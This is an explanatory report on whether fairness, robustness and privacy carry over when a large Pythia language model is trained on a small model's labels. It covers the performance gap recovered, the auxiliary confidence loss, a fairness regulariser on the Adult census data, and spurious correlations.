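# Which trustworthiness properties survive when a large language model is trained on a small model's labels: fairness, robustness, privacy and toxicity

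## How a large model is trained on a small model's labels, and what counts as transfer

A large model that learns a task only from a smaller model's answers often ends up better at the task than the smaller model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described the effect in language models at OpenAI. They proposed it as a stand-in for the problem of supervising models whose work people cannot judge, which nobody can yet study directly. Developers now steer language models partly by having people rate answers and training the model to give more of the highly rated kinds. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may not be able to if a future model writes a million lines of intricate code. In the experiments, a small model takes the place of the people and a large model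 takes the place of the future model.

Most of this research measures accuracy, the share of right answers. But a model can predict incomes accurately overall and still assign high incomes to men much more often than to women. It can classify film reviews well until someone rewrites them in Shakespearean English or changes a few letters to fool it. It can also memorise private text during training and repeat it later. Researchers group fairness, robustness, privacy and low toxicity under the name "trustworthiness". Higher accuracy doesn't show whether these properties pass from a small model to a large one, or whether the large model improves on the small one in these respects, as it often does in accuracy.

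*Generalizing Trust* (2025), by Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues at Harvard University, reports the main experiments on these properties. The experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models in many sizes, so this report calls the paper "the Pythia study".

### The procedure

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it for a much shorter time on examples of one task, each with a label, the answer the model should give. Weak-to-strong training needs two pretrained models of different sizes and a set of examples with true labels.

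1. Researchers split the examples into parts that do not overlap. They fine-tune the small model on the first part, using the true labels. This model is the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels a second part, the transfer set. Researchers set the true labels of these examples aside, so the student will learn from the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct answers.
3. Researchers fine-tune the large model on the transfer set with the supervisor's labels. This model is the student.
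4. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This model is the ceiling, the reference for what the student could have reached with perfect labels.

Researchers then usually test all three models on examples that none of them saw in training. In its experiment on adversarial robustness, the Pythia study used 40% of the examples to train the supervisor, 40% as the transfer set and 20% for testing. The transfer set is kept separate from the supervisor's training data because a model often reproduces the right answers on examples it has already trained on. If the supervisor labelled its own training data, the student would learn from labels close to the true ones, and its success would be weak evidence that it can learn from flawed labels.

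In ordinary knowledge distillation, developers train a small model on a large model's outputs, usually to get a cheaper model that performs nearly as well. Training a large model on a small model's labels reverses these roles, so the teacher is the weaker model.

The student is trained to match its supervisor's labels, errors included, and if it matched them perfectly it would be exactly as good as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues argued that it can do better because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks. On this view, the labels only have to bring out an ability the student already has, and somewhat unreliable labels can be enough for that.

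In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining affects a student's ability to beat its supervisor. Their students were hundreds of snapshots of Pythia and OLMo (another open model family) from different points in pretraining. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. The gain appeared fairly abruptly, and only after enough pretraining. A student's advantage over its supervisor therefore probably owes a lot to what it learned in pretraining, which matters when researchers measure robustness instead of accuracy.

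### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment with one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test examples, the student on 72% and the ceiling on 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling despite training on imperfect labels.

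Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently across all the tasks. They presented the methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

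They also named two ways in which the set-up may be easier than the real problem. First, a large model may have no representation of how a small model errs, whereas a future system will have learned a great deal about how people err and could more easily learn to imitate their errors. Second, the pretraining text already contains human-level work on these tasks, so the ability may be unusually easy to bring out. The second concern also seems to apply to robustness, since a student that was pretrained on Shakespeare may cope with Shakespearean film reviews whatever its supervisor does.

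By 2026 the method worked very well in some settings but did not reliably carry over to new ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) supervise one with four billion on chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and one of their methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, within the noise, when the team tried it with Anthropic's production training system. In *Trust Functions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, students matched and sometimes beat models trained on true labels, after a filter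 had removed the supervisor's least reliable labels. Theorists are still working out when the effect occurs. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found conditions under which the student gains nothing in simple two-layer networks. All these results measure how well the student performs the task, not whether it treats groups alike or leaks its training data.

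PGR is awkward to use for such properties. When the ceiling is only two points better than the supervisor, a one-point measurement error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5. When the ceiling is worse than the supervisor, the denominator is negative, so a student that does worse than the supervisor can get a positive score. Both can happen with trustworthiness, where models often differ by only a few percentage points and the larger one is not always better. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead judged success by how the three models ranked.

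### The auxiliary confidence loss

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's prediction is from its target, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. With ordinary training on weak labels, which Pawelczyk and colleagues call "naive", the only target is the supervisor's label. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current prediction:

loss = (1 − α) · ℓ(student, supervisor's label) + α · ℓ(student, student's own hardened prediction)

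Here ℓ is a classification loss such as cross-entropy, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Hardening a prediction means using a threshold to turn a probability into a definite answer. With a threshold of one half, a student's 80% probability that a review is positive becomes the answer "positive". In the Pythia study, the threshold depended on how common each class was in the dataset.

To see the effect of α, suppose the supervisor labelled this same review "negative". Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the target, so the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, against the supervisor's label and −ln 0.8, about 0.22, against the student's own hardened answer. With α = 0, the total loss is 1.61 and training pushes the student hard towards "negative". With α = 0.25, the total loss is 0.75 × 1.61 + 0.25 × 0.22, about 1.26, and the push is weaker.

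The direction of the push is more informative than its size. For a disagreement like this one, the combined loss is smallest when the student's probability for "positive" equals α. At α = 0.25, that point is on the negative side of the threshold, so a student trained on this example alone would adopt the supervisor's label. At α = 0.75, it is on the positive side, so the student would keep its own answer. At α = 1, the supervisor's labels drop out of the loss and the student trains only on its own predictions.

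Pawelczyk and colleagues used maximum values of α between about 0.1 and 0.3, including 0.1 for adversarial robustness and 0.25 for restyled text. In each case, α reached its maximum after a warm-up period. The students tended to get worse as the maximum was raised from 0 towards 1. Throughout the range they used, with a threshold near one half, the supervisor's label outweighs the student's own prediction on any single example where the two disagree. A student can still end up disagreeing with its supervisor, but mostly because of what it learned from other examples.

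The loss plays a much smaller role here than it did for GPT-4, and one plausible reason is that the students are smaller. The main student in the Pythia study has 410 million parameters and presumably learned far less about these tasks in pretraining than GPT-4 did, so its confident predictions make poorer labels. Fine-tuning also began with a newly added classification layer, whose outputs are close to arbitrary at first, and a large α early in training would reinforce them.

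The loss does not apply to the privacy experiment, because the models there generate free text rather than a single class prediction that could be converted to a hard label. Privacy results therefore exist only for naive students.

### How the Pythia study is built

The study consists of four experiments with the same design. In each, the researchers chose a property, a dataset to measure it on, and a regulariser, which is a change to training that promotes the property but somewhat reduces accuracy.

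| Property | Task and data | Regulariser | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Predict whether a person earns over $50,000, from US census records | Penalty when predictions vary with sex | Difference between the sexes in the rate of "high income" predictions |
| Robustness to restyled text | Classify the sentiment of rewritten sentences | Random noise on the numerical representations of words | Accuracy on the rewritten sentences |
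| Adversarial robustness | Six language tasks, with inputs altered to cause errors | Training on altered inputs alongside clean ones | Accuracy on the altered inputs |
| Privacy | Generate text after fine-tuning on emails from the company Enron | Limits on each example's influence, plus noise, during training | Share of an email's continuation that the model reproduces |

The supervisors have 14 million or 70 million parameters, and the students have 410 million or 1 billion. The main results pair the 14-million supervisor with the 410-million student, which is about 29 times as large. For fairness and the two kinds of robustness, Pawelczyk and colleagues also paired the 14-million supervisor with a student of 6.9 billion parameters. For privacy, their largest student had 410 million parameters, because the privacy regulariser needed too much memory for the 1-billion models and could not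 run across several processors, which ruled out 6.9 billion. The privacy findings therefore cover the narrowest range of model sizes, and every model in the study is small by 2026 standards.

Each experiment has three arms, which differ in where the researchers applied the regulariser. In the study's names for them, TFT stands for "trustworthiness fine-tuning" and WTS for "weak-to-strong".

| | Student without regulariser | Student with regulariser |
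|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor without regulariser** | No regularisation ("No TFT") | Not run |
| **Supervisor with regulariser** | Supervisor-only regularisation ("Weak TFT") | Regularisation of both ("Weak+WTS TFT") |

Choosing a ceiling takes more care here than in a study of accuracy, because a stronger regulariser usually improves the trustworthiness property but lowers accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained the large model on true labels at several regulariser strengths and picked the version with the best compromise between the two. In the arm without regularisation, the ceiling is also trained without a regulariser. For adversarial robustness, they compared regulariser strengths on the same test subset that supplied the final scores, which probably inflates the results a little.

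A property passes their test when the student scores better on it than the supervisor and the ceiling scores better than the student. Robustness to restyled text passes in every arm, while adversarial robustness passes in the first and third arms but fails in the second. Fairness passes only when both models have a regulariser, and privacy never passes.

The first condition is natural. The second is odd when the ceiling is a compromise rather than a true maximum, because a student fairer than the ceiling would fail despite achieving a better result. This could plausibly happen, since the students in *Trust Functions* sometimes beat models trained on true labels. The two conditions together also rule out success whenever the ceiling is no better than the supervisor, because no score can then lie between them. This is the case for privacy, where larger models tend to memorise more of their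 training text and the researchers, unlike in the other three experiments, tested the models on their own training data.

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how large a difference is. The study's improvements in fairness and adversarial robustness were at most 3 percentage points. For fairness, that was a large relative change, about 60% less unfairness, because the gap between the sexes was already small.

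Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues presented a version of *Generalizing Trust* as a poster at a 2025 ICML workshop on small-scale research, and published the final version at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026. The figures quoted here for the study, including sizes, settings and scores, come from the preprint. The ACL abstract reports the same main findings, that fairness and both kinds of robustness improve when both models have a regulariser, but privacy does not. The preprint's abstract describes testing whether a stronger model can "inherit" trustworthiness, and the later abstracts replace this word with "enhance".

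### Inheriting a property and surpassing the supervisor

Inheriting a property and surpassing the supervisor on it are different claims, and a result can support one without the other. A student inherits a property if it is fairer, more robust or more private because its supervisor was made so. Testing this requires comparing a student trained on a regularised supervisor's labels with one trained on an ordinary supervisor's labels. A student surpasses its supervisor if it scores better on the property than the supervisor does.

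An invented example shows how they differ. A bank trains models to approve loans and measures the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants in percentage points, where a smaller gap is better.

| | Supervisor's gap | Its student's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervisor | 10 | 10 |
| Supervisor with a fairness regulariser | 4 | 6 |

The bank changed only the source of the labels in the student's training, and the student's gap fell from 10 points to 6. The student inherited most of the improvement, but its gap is still larger than its supervisor's 4 points, so the result counts as a failure under the Pythia study's test.

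A result can also pass when the student gained nothing from its supervisor's extra robustness. For example, an ordinary supervisor might classify 70% of restyled reviews correctly and its student 76%. If a regulariser raises the supervisor to 73% and a new student again scores 76%, both students surpass their supervisors, and both results pass as long as the ceiling is above 76%. But the second student did no better than the first, and its robustness may have come from pretraining.

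The preprint contains cases of the first kind. With supervisor-only regularisation, the supervisor's accuracy on adversarial inputs rose from 71% to 78%. The students were also more accurate than those trained without regularisation, but they did not reach 78%. Adversarial robustness therefore failed a test it had passed without regularisation, mainly because the supervisor had become harder to beat. Under the same regularisation, the students were also fairer than before but still no fairer than their supervisors.

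The comparison that matters depends on the goal. A large model must surpass its small supervisor if it is meant to correct the supervisor's faults. But someone who has carefully vetted a small model may only want a large one that is nearly as fair. Inheritance is enough for that purpose, and several of the results the study counts as failures are encouraging.

### The arm that is missing

Inheritance is easiest to see by comparing the first two arms, because they differ only in the supervisor's regulariser. The third arm produces the study's best results, but the source of its improvement is harder to identify.

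Suppose the bank also adds the fairness regulariser to the student's training, and the student's gap falls to 2 points, below its supervisor's 4. The bank's three existing arms can't show how much the fair supervisor contributed, because none of them applies the regulariser to a student with an ordinary supervisor. If that student also had a gap of 2 points, the fair supervisor contributed nothing beyond the student's own regulariser. If it had a gap of 7, the fair supervisor reduced the gap by 5 points. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that regularising both models amplified the transfer, but the bank would need this fourth arm to conclude that fairness was passed on and amplified.

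In the preprint, every student with a regulariser has a supervisor with one too. The equations would also allow a regularised student with an unregularised supervisor, since each model has its own regulariser strength and the supervisor's could be set to zero. The ACL abstract still names only two fine-tuning strategies that use regularisation, one for the supervisor and one that extends it to the transfer.

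The gap matters more because the student's regulariser adds information that the labels do not contain. Penalising predictions that vary with sex requires data on the sex of every person in the transfer set, and adversarial training requires altered versions of the transfer examples. The student then learns fairness or robustness partly from this extra information, so the third arm is a weaker test than the second of what a small model's labels can convey.

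The missing combination is also arguably closest to the situation weak-to-strong experiments are meant to imitate. If the supervisors are people, developers can add a penalty term only to the student's training.

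## Fairness: predicting income from census records

The fairness experiment uses Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people drawn from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. It lists 14 facts about each person, such as age, education and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose sex as the protected attribute, the characteristic that should not affect how often a model predicts a high income.

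In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to its source and rebuilt it from the survey records. By then, Adult had appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness. The rebuilt version has 49,531 rows and includes each person's exact income, so the researchers could move the income threshold and see what changed. The Pythia study used this version but gives the row count of the original.

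The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It exceeded the incomes of 76% of all people and 89% of women, so a model that predicts "low" for every woman is right 89% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to around $25,000, making predictions equal between groups reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near $50,000. If a model can be made fair on Adult with little loss of accuracy, the choice of threshold is probably part of the reason.

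### Two measures of unfairness

Demographic parity requires a model to predict "high income" equally often for both sexes:

P(prediction = high | man) = P(prediction = high | woman)

The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and a smaller gap counts as fairer. A hypothetical model's predictions for 200 people illustrate this.

| | Men | Women |
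|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High earners | 30 | 10 |
| High earners the model predicts as high | 21 | 6 |
| Low earners | 70 | 90 |
| Low earners the model predicts as high | 7 | 9 |
| All "high" predictions | 28 | 15 |

The model predicts a high income for 28% of the men and 15% of the women, so the demographic parity difference is 13 percentage points.

The second measure, equalised odds, takes account of who actually has a high income. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it. It requires the model to predict "high" at the same rate for men and women among high earners, and also among low earners. In the table, the model finds 70% of the high-earning men but only 60% of the high-earning women, a gap of 10 points. It wrongly predicts a high income for 10% of low earners of either sex, so they show no gap. Pawelczyk and colleagues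 checked only the rate among high earners.

A perfect model would predict "high" for 30 men and 10 women. It would satisfy equalised odds exactly, but its demographic parity difference would be 20 points, worse than the flawed model's 13. The real data have a similar gap. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) reports 9,539 high earners among 30,527 men (31%) and 1,669 among 14,695 women (11%). A student that corrects its supervisor's mistakes therefore moves towards a gap of about 20 points. There is no reason to expect demographic parity to improve when students become more accurate than their supervisors in this way, and it could get worse.

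Zafar and colleagues recommended measuring equal rates mainly where the labels record past decisions that may have been biased, such as loan approvals. They warned that the measure can mislead where the true outcome is known. Adult's labels are recorded incomes, which is a reason to prefer equalised odds, although discrimination may have affected those incomes.

### The regulariser

To make a model fairer, Pawelczyk and colleagues added a second term to its training loss:

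loss = average over people of [ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · (a − ā) · f(x) ]

Here f(x) is the model's score for a person, y is the label, and a is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other. The average of a, written ā, is the share of people with a = 1. The weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The student's version has the same added term but uses its own λ and the supervisor's labels instead of y.

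Averaged over everyone, the added term is λ times the covariance between sex and score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. With only two groups, the covariance reduces to something simpler:

covariance = ā · (1 − ā) · (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 0)

About 67.5% of the people in Zafar's version of the Adult dataset are men. If a = 1 stands for men, the factor multiplying the difference in mean scores is 0.675 × 0.325, or about 0.22. Mean scores of 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women then give a covariance of about 0.22 × 0.20, or 0.044.

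The term acts on average scores, but demographic parity depends on the decisions made from individual scores. Suppose two men score 0.6, two men score 0.2 and four women all score 0.4. Both groups average 0.4, so the covariance is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts a high income for half the men and none of the women.

Pawelczyk and colleagues write the covariance term without an absolute value for both the supervisor and the student, so training can lower the loss by pushing the covariance below zero. With a = 1 for men, the term pushes every man's score down and every woman's score up, and the push stays just as strong after the two groups' average scores are equal. A large enough λ would reward a model for scoring women above men. If a = 1 stood for women, the covariance would start out negative, and the term would reward a model for widening the existing gap.

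The method comes from Zafar and colleagues, who guarded against this by treating a gap in favour of women as a fault, just like a gap in favour of men. In one version, they kept the covariance within a small tolerance of zero. In another, they minimised its absolute value while limiting how much the ordinary loss could rise.

The unsigned term can still work. For the simple classifiers that Zafar and colleagues used, the best model under the two-sided limit is also the best under an unsigned penalty, provided that λ is the right size and the groups are coded the right way round. The penalty can fail if λ is too large or the coding is wrong. In the Pythia experiments, measured unfairness fell at a range of λ values, so the term evidently pushed in the right direction. Either the coding was favourable and λ moderate, or the code contained an absolute value that the printed formula lacks.

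### Results in the three arms

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that supervisor and student were equally unfair when neither was regularised. Regularising only the supervisor made its students fairer, with or without the auxiliary confidence loss, but not fairer than the supervisor. Regularising both models made the students fairer than the supervisor by a statistically significant margin.

In this last arm, the student with the auxiliary loss was also fairer than the naive student. A likely reason is that the auxiliary loss shifts some weight from labels that still contain the supervisor's gap to the student's own predictions, which the regulariser has already moved towards parity.

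Fairness improved by up to 3 percentage points, or 60%, while accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%. The pattern held with a supervisor of 70 million parameters or a student of 1 billion. With a student of 6.9 billion, results varied when only the supervisor had a regulariser, but the student was again the fairer of the two when both had one. Equalised odds, measured on high earners only, gave the same ranking as demographic parity.

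The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. If 3 points are 60% of the original unfairness, the original gap was only about 5 points, a quarter of the gap in the true labels. The small models may have seldom predicted a high income for anyone. A model that always answers "low" is right for about 75% of the people in Adult and is perfectly fair by both measures. A regulariser could then narrow the gap by removing a few of the "high" predictions for men, with very little loss of accuracy. Alternatively, the researchers may have tested on a sample in which men's and women's incomes differed less than in the full data. The share of "high" predictions for each sex would distinguish the two explanations.

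### Why students copy parity but do not improve on it

Logistic regression is the simplest example of why a student ends up with its supervisor's gap. Once training has minimized the loss, no small change to the model can lower it further. If sex is among the inputs, one such change is to raise or lower all the men's scores together. The average probability that the model gives to men must therefore equal the share of men labeled "high", and the same goes for women. If a supervisor labels 12% of men and 9% of women in the transfer set "high", the student's average probabilities for them will be 12% and 9%.

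A language model with a classification layer ends in a similar calculation, so the result should hold approximately for the Pythia students too. It explains the first two arms, where students inherit the gap of an ordinary supervisor or the smaller gap of a fairer one, without any fairness term in their own training. But nothing in the labels pushes the student's gap below 3 points.

Accuracy differs from fairness because a wrong label often conflicts with the labels of similar people and with what the student learned in pretraining, so the student can override it. A gap between groups in the rate of high-income labels is a pattern across the whole transfer set, so it doesn't look like an error. On Adult, the gap in the true labels is even larger.

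However, matching average probabilities does not guarantee matching decisions. If a model gives everyone in some group a 60% probability of "high", a 50% threshold classifies 100% of them as "high". Models can exaggerate a bias in this way. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) examined when models do this. They divided images into two artificial groups by inverting some of them, and controlled how strongly group and label were related. Image classifiers added no bias when group and label were unrelated, but consistently exaggerated the link when the two were partly related.

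This suggests that bringing the supervisor's labels close to parity also leaves the student a smaller gap to amplify, though any remaining gap could still grow. Hall and colleagues saw amplification mainly where the group was easier to recognise than the class, and sex is surely easier to recognise than income in a census row. Amplification was lowest at a medium model capacity and rose on both sides of it, so using a larger model did not reliably prevent it. The gap did not grow in the Pythia students, but it started at about 5 points, so there was little to amplify.

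In the third arm, then, the student's improvement over its supervisor has to come from its own regulariser. The regulariser needs to know each person's sex during training, and census rows include this. With emails or online comments, developers would often have to guess the writer's sex, and wrong guesses would make the regulariser less effective.

### When labels are less accurate for one group

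A supervisor can give men and women "high" labels at equal rates but with unequal accuracy. For example, it might give the label to 10% of men and 10% of women, choosing the men accurately and the women almost at random. Demographic parity would be perfect, but the student would learn very little about women's incomes.

*Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly this can go in weak supervision, an older technique than weak-to-strong training. Developers combine several imperfect sources of labels, such as hand-written rules and existing models, and train a new model on the result. The paper assumes that each source works best at some central point and becomes less reliable further away. The strength of the link between a source's labels and the true labels is θ/(1 + d), where θ is the strength at the centre and d is the distance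 from it. With θ = 1.5, a source is right about 95% of the time at its centre and 65% of the time at a distance of 4.

Shin and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a credit-score rule to review loans. The rule may work well for people born in the country and poorly for immigrants, who have had less time to build up a credit history. They proved that as one group's data move further from the centre, the source's accuracy on that group falls to one half, no better than guessing, while its accuracy on the other group doesn't change. This happens even if a model trained on true labels could treat both groups perfectly fairly. The theorem establishes how bad the outcome can be but doesn't estimate how often real sources behave like this. A supervisor fine-tuned on true labels for both sexes, as in the Pythia study, should be less likely to fail on one of them than a hand-written rule.

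To correct such sources, Shin and colleagues first estimate, without true labels, how accurate each one is on each group. If a source is clearly less accurate on one group, they match that group's members to similar members of the other group and use the labels the source gave those matches. Two of the three variants of this method find the matches through optimal transport, which maps one group's data onto the other's with as little total movement as possible. The table gives the demographic parity difference in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets, for whichever variant had the smallest difference.

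| Dataset | True labels | Weak labels | Corrected weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21.6 (82.4%) | 47.5 (71.7%) | 42.9 (72.3%) |
| Bank Marketing | 12.8 (91.2%) | 54.3 (67.4%) | 9.5 (89.2%) |
| CivilComments | 8.3 (89.3%) | 56.0 (85.4%) | 2.8 (88.2%) |

The 82.5% reduction in Shin and colleagues' abstract comes from Bank Marketing, a dataset about which customers sign up for a bank deposit. On Adult, the correction hardly helped, and one variant raised the gap to 89.3 points. They suspected that the way the table encodes categories had distorted the distances between people. When they rewrote each row as a sentence and compared the sentences with the language model BERT, the gap fell to between 0 and 3.2 points. In the variant with a gap of zero, the share of high earners it found still differed by 17.8 points between the groups.

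On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the model treats the two groups alike mostly because it hardly ever flags a comment from either. Its F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms, fell from 0.223 to 0.047. Only about a tenth of the comments are positive cases, so the model could still reach 88% accuracy while flagging almost nothing. The small gaps in the Pythia study may have the same explanation.

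Weak labels do not always widen the gap between groups. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts for detecting hate speech, the gap was 17 points with weak labels and 24 with true labels. Shin and colleagues also used this dataset to combine their correction with a second method, which adjusts the final model's decision thresholds to equalise the groups' rates. One of their four results comes from a setup similar to the one missing from the Pythia study, in which the labels come from an ordinary source and a fairness step is applied to the model that learns from them.

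| | Original weak labels | Corrected weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary thresholds** | 17.1 points (58.4%) | 7.2 points (61.2%) |
| **Thresholds adjusted for parity** | 0.5 points (53.9%) | 0.2 points (60.7%) |

Adjusting the final model was enough to remove nearly all of the gap, whichever labels it was trained on. Better labels mainly recovered accuracy lost in the adjustment. If the Pythia students behaved similarly, a fair supervisor would add little to the fairness of a regularised student, but could reduce the accuracy it loses to regularisation. The comparison is loose, since the final model here was a logistic regression and was adjusted after training.

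### Tests on language models since 2025

Later experiments on language models bear on the question only indirectly, because they mostly train smaller models on larger ones' outputs or measure something other than group rates. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) comes closest. It applied several debiasing methods to BERT, T5 and image models, then distilled the large models into smaller ones. But it studied biases that were shortcuts in the data, such as superficial cues in a pair of sentences, rather than unequal treatment of people.

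Students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and debiasing carried over best between models of similar size. The Pythia pairs differ much more in size, but there the student is the larger model and has spare capacity. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models with the same debiasing methods but no teacher. On the language tasks, these models did about as well as the students with teachers on examples where the shortcuts fail, and average scores differed by at most one point. A student with its own debiasing method gained almost nothing from a debiased teacher, much as in the HateXplain results.

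*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a stronger reasoning model gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Without the teacher's own rate, it is unclear whether the distilled models inherited the increase from the teacher or the fine-tuning itself caused it.

Training on model-written examples introduces bias in additional ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) attributes the effects to mismatches between the model's answers and human values, between groups in the generated data, and between generated and real data. Weak-to-strong training on Adult avoids the last two, because the people in the transfer set are real and the supervisor supplies only the labels.

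The argument that a student reproduces the rates in its labels may also be weaker outside classification. According to *Position* (2026), giving women the desired share of the training data is not enough to obtain that share in a model's output, and no existing training method achieves it. The paper also cites evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning. A supervisor's fair labels may constrain a student less when it writes free text, which leaves more room for such bias than answering only "high" or "low".

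## Group imbalance: when the labels carry a spurious correlation

High-earning women make up less than 4% of the people in the Adult data, so a model can score well overall while using sex to predict income and misclassifying many of these women. A correlation is spurious when a feature goes along with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is a model that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model that only distinguishes grass from sand will usually be right. It makes most of its mistakes on the minority group, which consists of cows on sand and camels on grass.

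Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether a student still surpasses its supervisor when the minority group is under-represented. The group can be rare in two places:

- The supervisor's share, s, is the minority group's share of the labelled examples that train the supervisor.
- The transfer share, t, is its share of the transfer set.

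A share of one half means that the data are balanced and the background doesn't help predict the label. The supervisor's share is often fixed because the supervisor has already been trained, but developers can choose what goes into the transfer set. Liu and colleagues found that the student usually gains most when the two shares match, so making the transfer set as balanced as possible can reduce the gain.

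### Why mismatched shares hurt the student

In the mathematical model, each input has core features (the animal), which determine the label, and group features, which show whether the background is typical. The supervisor and student each predict a number by linear regression on features fixed in pretraining. The supervisor's features mix the animal with its background, while the student's partly separate them. For example, a strong model that has learned where cows and camels live can represent "typical background" compactly. A weaker model without this knowledge needs a less direct method, such as counting which combinations are common.

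With unlimited labelled data, both models would learn the task perfectly, no matter how rare the minority group was. The errors come from noise in a limited set of labels, which leads the supervisor to put some weight on the background.

The supervisor is most reliable on data with the same mix of groups as its training set, much as a line fitted to noisy points is most reliable at their average. The line's expected squared error grows with the squared distance from that average. If the student represents the background in a completely different way, it can't reproduce the part of the supervisor's error that varies with the background. But it does learn the supervisor's average error over the transfer set, and it makes that error on every input. That average error is smallest when the transfer set has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training set.

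For such a dissimilar pair and a very large transfer set, the theorem reduces to two short formulas:

supervisor's error = k + D · (e − s)²

student's error = 1 + D · (t − s)²

Here e is the minority share in the test data. The number k is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's group features. D is the squared distance between the two groups in those features, relative to the spread within each group. Both errors are in the same unit, which shrinks as the supervisor gets more labelled data.

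When the shares t and s are equal, the student's error is 1 and the supervisor's is at least 2, so the student gains on any test data. More generally, Liu and colleagues proved that a student with enough transfer data gains whenever the shares are equal. The gain shrinks as the squared difference between the shares grows.

For example, if the supervisor's share is 0.4, the test set is balanced, k = 2 and D = 20 (groups about 4.5 standard deviations apart), then the supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2.

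| Transfer share | Squared difference | Student's error | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

Doubling the difference from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the added error, from 0.2 to 0.8. At a transfer share of 0.1, the student is worse than its supervisor, and more transfer data would not fix this. Liu and colleagues use the same two shares, 0.4 and 0.1, as their example of failure. With k = 2, the student does not gain when D exceeds 12.5.

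Real pairs of models usually have something in common, and the more similar their group features are, the less the student gains, because it can copy more of the supervisor's background-related errors. The best transfer share can also differ from the supervisor's share. In simulations where the supervisor's share was 0.1, the best transfer share rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the student's own features separated the groups more strongly.

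### Equal errors for both groups

Liu and colleagues also derived a result about fairness, which they measure by group risk disparity. This is the absolute difference between the student's error on the majority group and its error on the minority group, excluding noise that no model could predict. A disparity of zero counts as fair. Unlike demographic parity, this measure depends on whether the predictions are correct.

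The student's error in the formula above doesn't depend on e, so it is the same on an all-majority test set (e = 0) as on an all-minority one (e = 1). A dissimilar student with unlimited transfer data is therefore fair in this sense even if its supervisor is badly biased.

With limited transfer data, some disparity remains in proportion to 1 − 2t, so it disappears when the transfer set is balanced. A straight-line fit is most reliable at the average of its training data. In a balanced set, this average lies midway between the groups, so the student's fit is equally reliable for both.

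Errors can be equal and still be large. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the supervisor's data, k and D are the same as before, and the transfer set is very large.

| | Error on majority | Error on minority |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2.05 | 20.05 |
| Student, balanced transfer set | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Student, transfer share of 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The balanced transfer set greatly helps the minority, but it makes the student worse than its supervisor on the majority. Matching the supervisor's share gives both groups a lower error and is just as fair. In this model, balancing helps fairness mainly when transfer data are scarce, and even then it may reduce accuracy.

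If the two models represent the groups similarly, a balanced transfer set no longer guarantees fairness. The remaining disparity is proportional to 1 − 2s, so it depends on how unbalanced the supervisor's own data were.

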